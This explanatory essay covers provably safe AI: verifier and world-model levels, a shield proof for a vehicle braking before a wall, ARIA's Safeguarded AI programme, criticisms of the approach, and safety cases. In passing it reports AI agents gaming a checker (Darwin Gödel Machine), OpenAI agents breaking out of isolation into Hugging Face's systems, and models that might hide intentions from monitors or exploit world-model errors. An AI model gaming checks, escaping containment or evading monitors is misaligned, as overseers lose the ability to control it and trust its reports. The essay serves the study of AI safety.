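| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
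| Specification | 1: human judges go by their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

The highest level for world models uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The earlier example of a robot that caps its own speed commands has this kind of guarantee, but only about those commands.

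Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search can run for a limited time and the user knows how much it hasn't covered. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a checker with a few hundred lines of code can confirm a proof that nobody could read.

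A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. With a level 9 verifier and a level 1 world model, we could prove that a plan is safe in a simulator but have little reason to think it is safe in reality. A system can still combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

### Verifying the plan instead of the planner

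Most versions of these proposals do not verify the general-purpose model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof about the AI system's output instead of a proof about the system, and say that the guarantee then holds even if nobody understands how the system works.

One proposed example is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same as the C program and to have none of the security faults on a given list. The world model defines which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The resulting theorem applies only to that Rust program, so the next translation needs its own proof.

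Verifying the translated program is much easier than verifying the language model, because the program is smaller and has a definite purpose. A plan for a robot or a controller for a machine can have these advantages too.

The approach resembles the output filters discussed earlier, except that the verifier also checks the output's predicted effects. This adds the risk that an AI system searching for plans the verifier will accept finds one that passes only because the world model is wrong, much as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by seeking a higher score. That should help, but it wouldn't stop a system that had detected a mistake in the world model and aimed to exploit it.

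### A shield for a vehicle

When a system has to act too quickly for anyone to prove each plan safe, designers can put a shield around a learned controller. The shield is a simple program that checks each proposed action and hands control to a verified backup if the action could lead to danger. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for self-driving vehicles, with a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules.

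Suppose a vehicle is driving straight towards a wall and never reverses. Its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v metres per second it can stop within v²/10 metres. Its engine adds at most 2 metres per second every second. The shield works like this:

```
every 0.1 seconds, at distance x from the wall and speed v:
    if 0.1·v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/10 ≤ x
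    then obey the learned controller for 0.1 seconds
    else brake fully for 0.1 seconds
```

In 0.1 seconds the vehicle travels at most 0.1·v + 0.01 metres and its speed increases by at most 0.2 metres per second. So the shield checks whether the vehicle could still stop in time if the learned controller accelerated as hard as possible for those 0.1 seconds. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the shield lets the controller act only if the wall is at least 42.8 metres away.

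To prove that the vehicle never crashes, we show that v²/10 ≤ x at all times, meaning that the vehicle always has enough room to stop. We assume that this is true at the start. There are two cases for each interval:

1. If the learned controller acts, the distance left is at least (v + 0.2)²/10 throughout the interval. The speed is never more than v + 0.2, so the vehicle still has room to stop.
2. If the vehicle brakes from v to a lower speed w, it travels at most (v² − w²)/10 metres. It had at least v²/10 metres to begin with, so at least w²/10 metres remain, which is enough room to stop from w.

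By induction, there is always enough room. If the vehicle reaches the wall, x is 0, so v must be 0 too, and it has stopped.

As with the output filter, the proof doesn't depend on what is inside the learned controller. But it does assume that the brakes work as described and respond at once, that the sensors are exact and that the wall doesn't move. On an icy road, the brakes might only slow the vehicle by 2.5 metres per second every second. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to this vehicle. If the shield starts braking 42 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the vehicle hits the wall at nearly 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h.

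We could design the shield for icy roads instead. At the same speed, it would then start braking about 84 metres from the wall, even on a dry road, so the vehicle would be safer but less useful. Another option is a run-time monitor, which checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold. It could switch to the more cautious shield when it detects ice, but detecting the ice 42 metres from the wall would be too late.

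A shield also needs a safe backup action. Stopping works for a vehicle near a wall, but it could cause a collision on a motorway, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The programme would develop the mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them and apply both to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

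In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main round of funding for training AI systems and moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports Dalrymple's explanation that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, partly because it concluded that the original plan had been wrong to assume that dangerous AI systems might not become openly available. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, had taken over from Dalrymple as director.

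The new aim is a set of open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write verified software and, later, verified models and controllers. One planned tool is a shared database that accepts a new theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. The programme also aims to help people review specifications, since Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, the specifications and assumptions will increasingly be what people still have to trust. She also notes that people who receive a proof need reason to believe it is about the system they are using.

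Cybersecurity is an easier place to start than an energy grid, because a program's environment consists largely of other programs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of which was a helicopter that can carry a crew.

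ARIA's published accounts of Safeguarded AI don't yet include a comparable result. One team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising uses. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also announces £22 million for eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove things about software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

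### Whether the world model is right

Some critics doubt that the original, more ambitious goal is achievable. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, objects that a world model only shifts the safety problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

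Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to objections like this. They say that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. I find no fault with that comparison, but a world model helps only if its assumptions are easier to check than the AI system. For the vehicle they are, because an engineer can measure how fast the brakes slow it on different surfaces, whereas nobody can list everything a large neural network might do.

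Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in the human body does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a more modest version, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, which a simple program can check, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

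Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, while a proof of safety needs a model that is right about every plan the verifier might accept. The attacker's knowledge might also be inside a neural network, in a form that no verifier can use.

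In 2024, Andrew Dickson objected more generally that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied that physicists do know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. He added that we don't have to verify existing systems, because we can design new ones to be verifiable. CSER gave a similar answer to the argument from the halting problem.

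Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to predict what a drug will do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. People can design things such as brakes, locks and computer chips to be easier to verify, but they can't redesign the human body that way. Omohundro's reply is strongest for the goal he has since emphasised, making computers and other infrastructure withstand attacks by AI systems.

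Even a specification that is easy to write can leave out how the hardware behaves physically. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware as well, down to the sensors and memory, which requires a model of every physical attack that matters.

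*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. For most systems, ordinary hazards such as icy roads are a more pressing problem than changes in physical theory.

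### Harms that are hard to specify

A conversation can do harm without breaking any physical rule. To prove that a chatbot never manipulates people, we would first have to define how manipulation differs from honest persuasion. This is hard because an honest argument can change somebody's mind as thoroughly as a dishonest one, and the same message, such as advice to stop taking a medicine, could save one reader and kill another.

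Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. We could also use a substitute that is easy to measure, such as whether users later say they were satisfied, but a manipulative chatbot might be especially good at getting them to say so.

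In the pedestrian example, the vehicle could leave enough room for anything the pedestrian might do, because pedestrians can't move faster than a certain speed. No comparable limit applies to how people respond to words, so allowing for every possible response doesn't help much here. If the world model allows any response to any message, the verifier can't certify any message as safe. If the model rules out some responses, the guarantee is only as good as our reasons for ruling them out.

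Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, and that AI could help people write better specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also point out that we can sometimes specify what a whole system must do without specifying its parts. For example, we can require that a vehicle not hit pedestrians without defining what a pedestrian looks like. For manipulation, though, we lack a definition of the harm itself.

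Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the definition by proposing that programs shouldn't be able to post on social media without proof that a human is posting. This requirement is easier to specify and could stop large numbers of automated accounts. It wouldn't stop a person from posting what an AI system wrote, or a chatbot from manipulating someone in a private conversation.

### What has been proved so far

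Both proposals are arguments about what is possible, and neither describes an existing system. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI wasn't yet good enough at verifying code for their plan, but that they hoped it soon would be. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, but the other parts have progressed less. Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which somebody would still have to translate from ordinary English into mathematics.

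The theorems about systems that people have built are narrower, covering a kernel, a compiler, small neural networks and controllers whose surroundings engineers can describe. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI system will avoid harming people, even relative to a realistic world model.

### Safety cases

For their most capable models, developers are starting to offer safety cases instead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems don't pose an unacceptable risk.

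OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any advanced model continues reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges each time AI becomes more capable.

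The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines for training. They say developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep models in isolated environments, and monitor what the models do, with alerts that can pause training automatically. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training.

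According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases as a process by November 2026. It says it can't yet fully rely on its models being aligned, so during training it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring and cuts the training systems off from the internet. It had learned in July that isolation alone wasn't enough, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model's behaviour.

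A safety case can include a proof. For the vehicle near the wall, it might combine the theorem about the shield with brake tests on wet and icy roads, evidence that the sensors are accurate and a plan for maintenance. A computer can check the theorem, but people have to judge whether the rest is convincing. The advantage over the theorem alone is that a safety case can address whether the theorem's assumptions are true.

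Most of the evidence about today's models comes from tests, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving vehicle covers a million miles without a failure, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this claim is too strong, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing the test. With 95% confidence, we could claim only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles, assuming conditions stay the same. Conditions might change if, for example, other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving vehicles as they get used to them.

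Developers also rely on several safeguards at once. If an isolated environment and a monitor each fail to stop one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only one in a million. If they fail on the same actions, they miss one in 1,000. A model clever enough to escape from its environment may also be good at hiding its intentions from the monitor, so a safety case needs evidence that the failures are unrelated. OpenAI tests its isolation by having its strongest models try to break out, but the next model it trains may be better at breaking out than the models used in the test.
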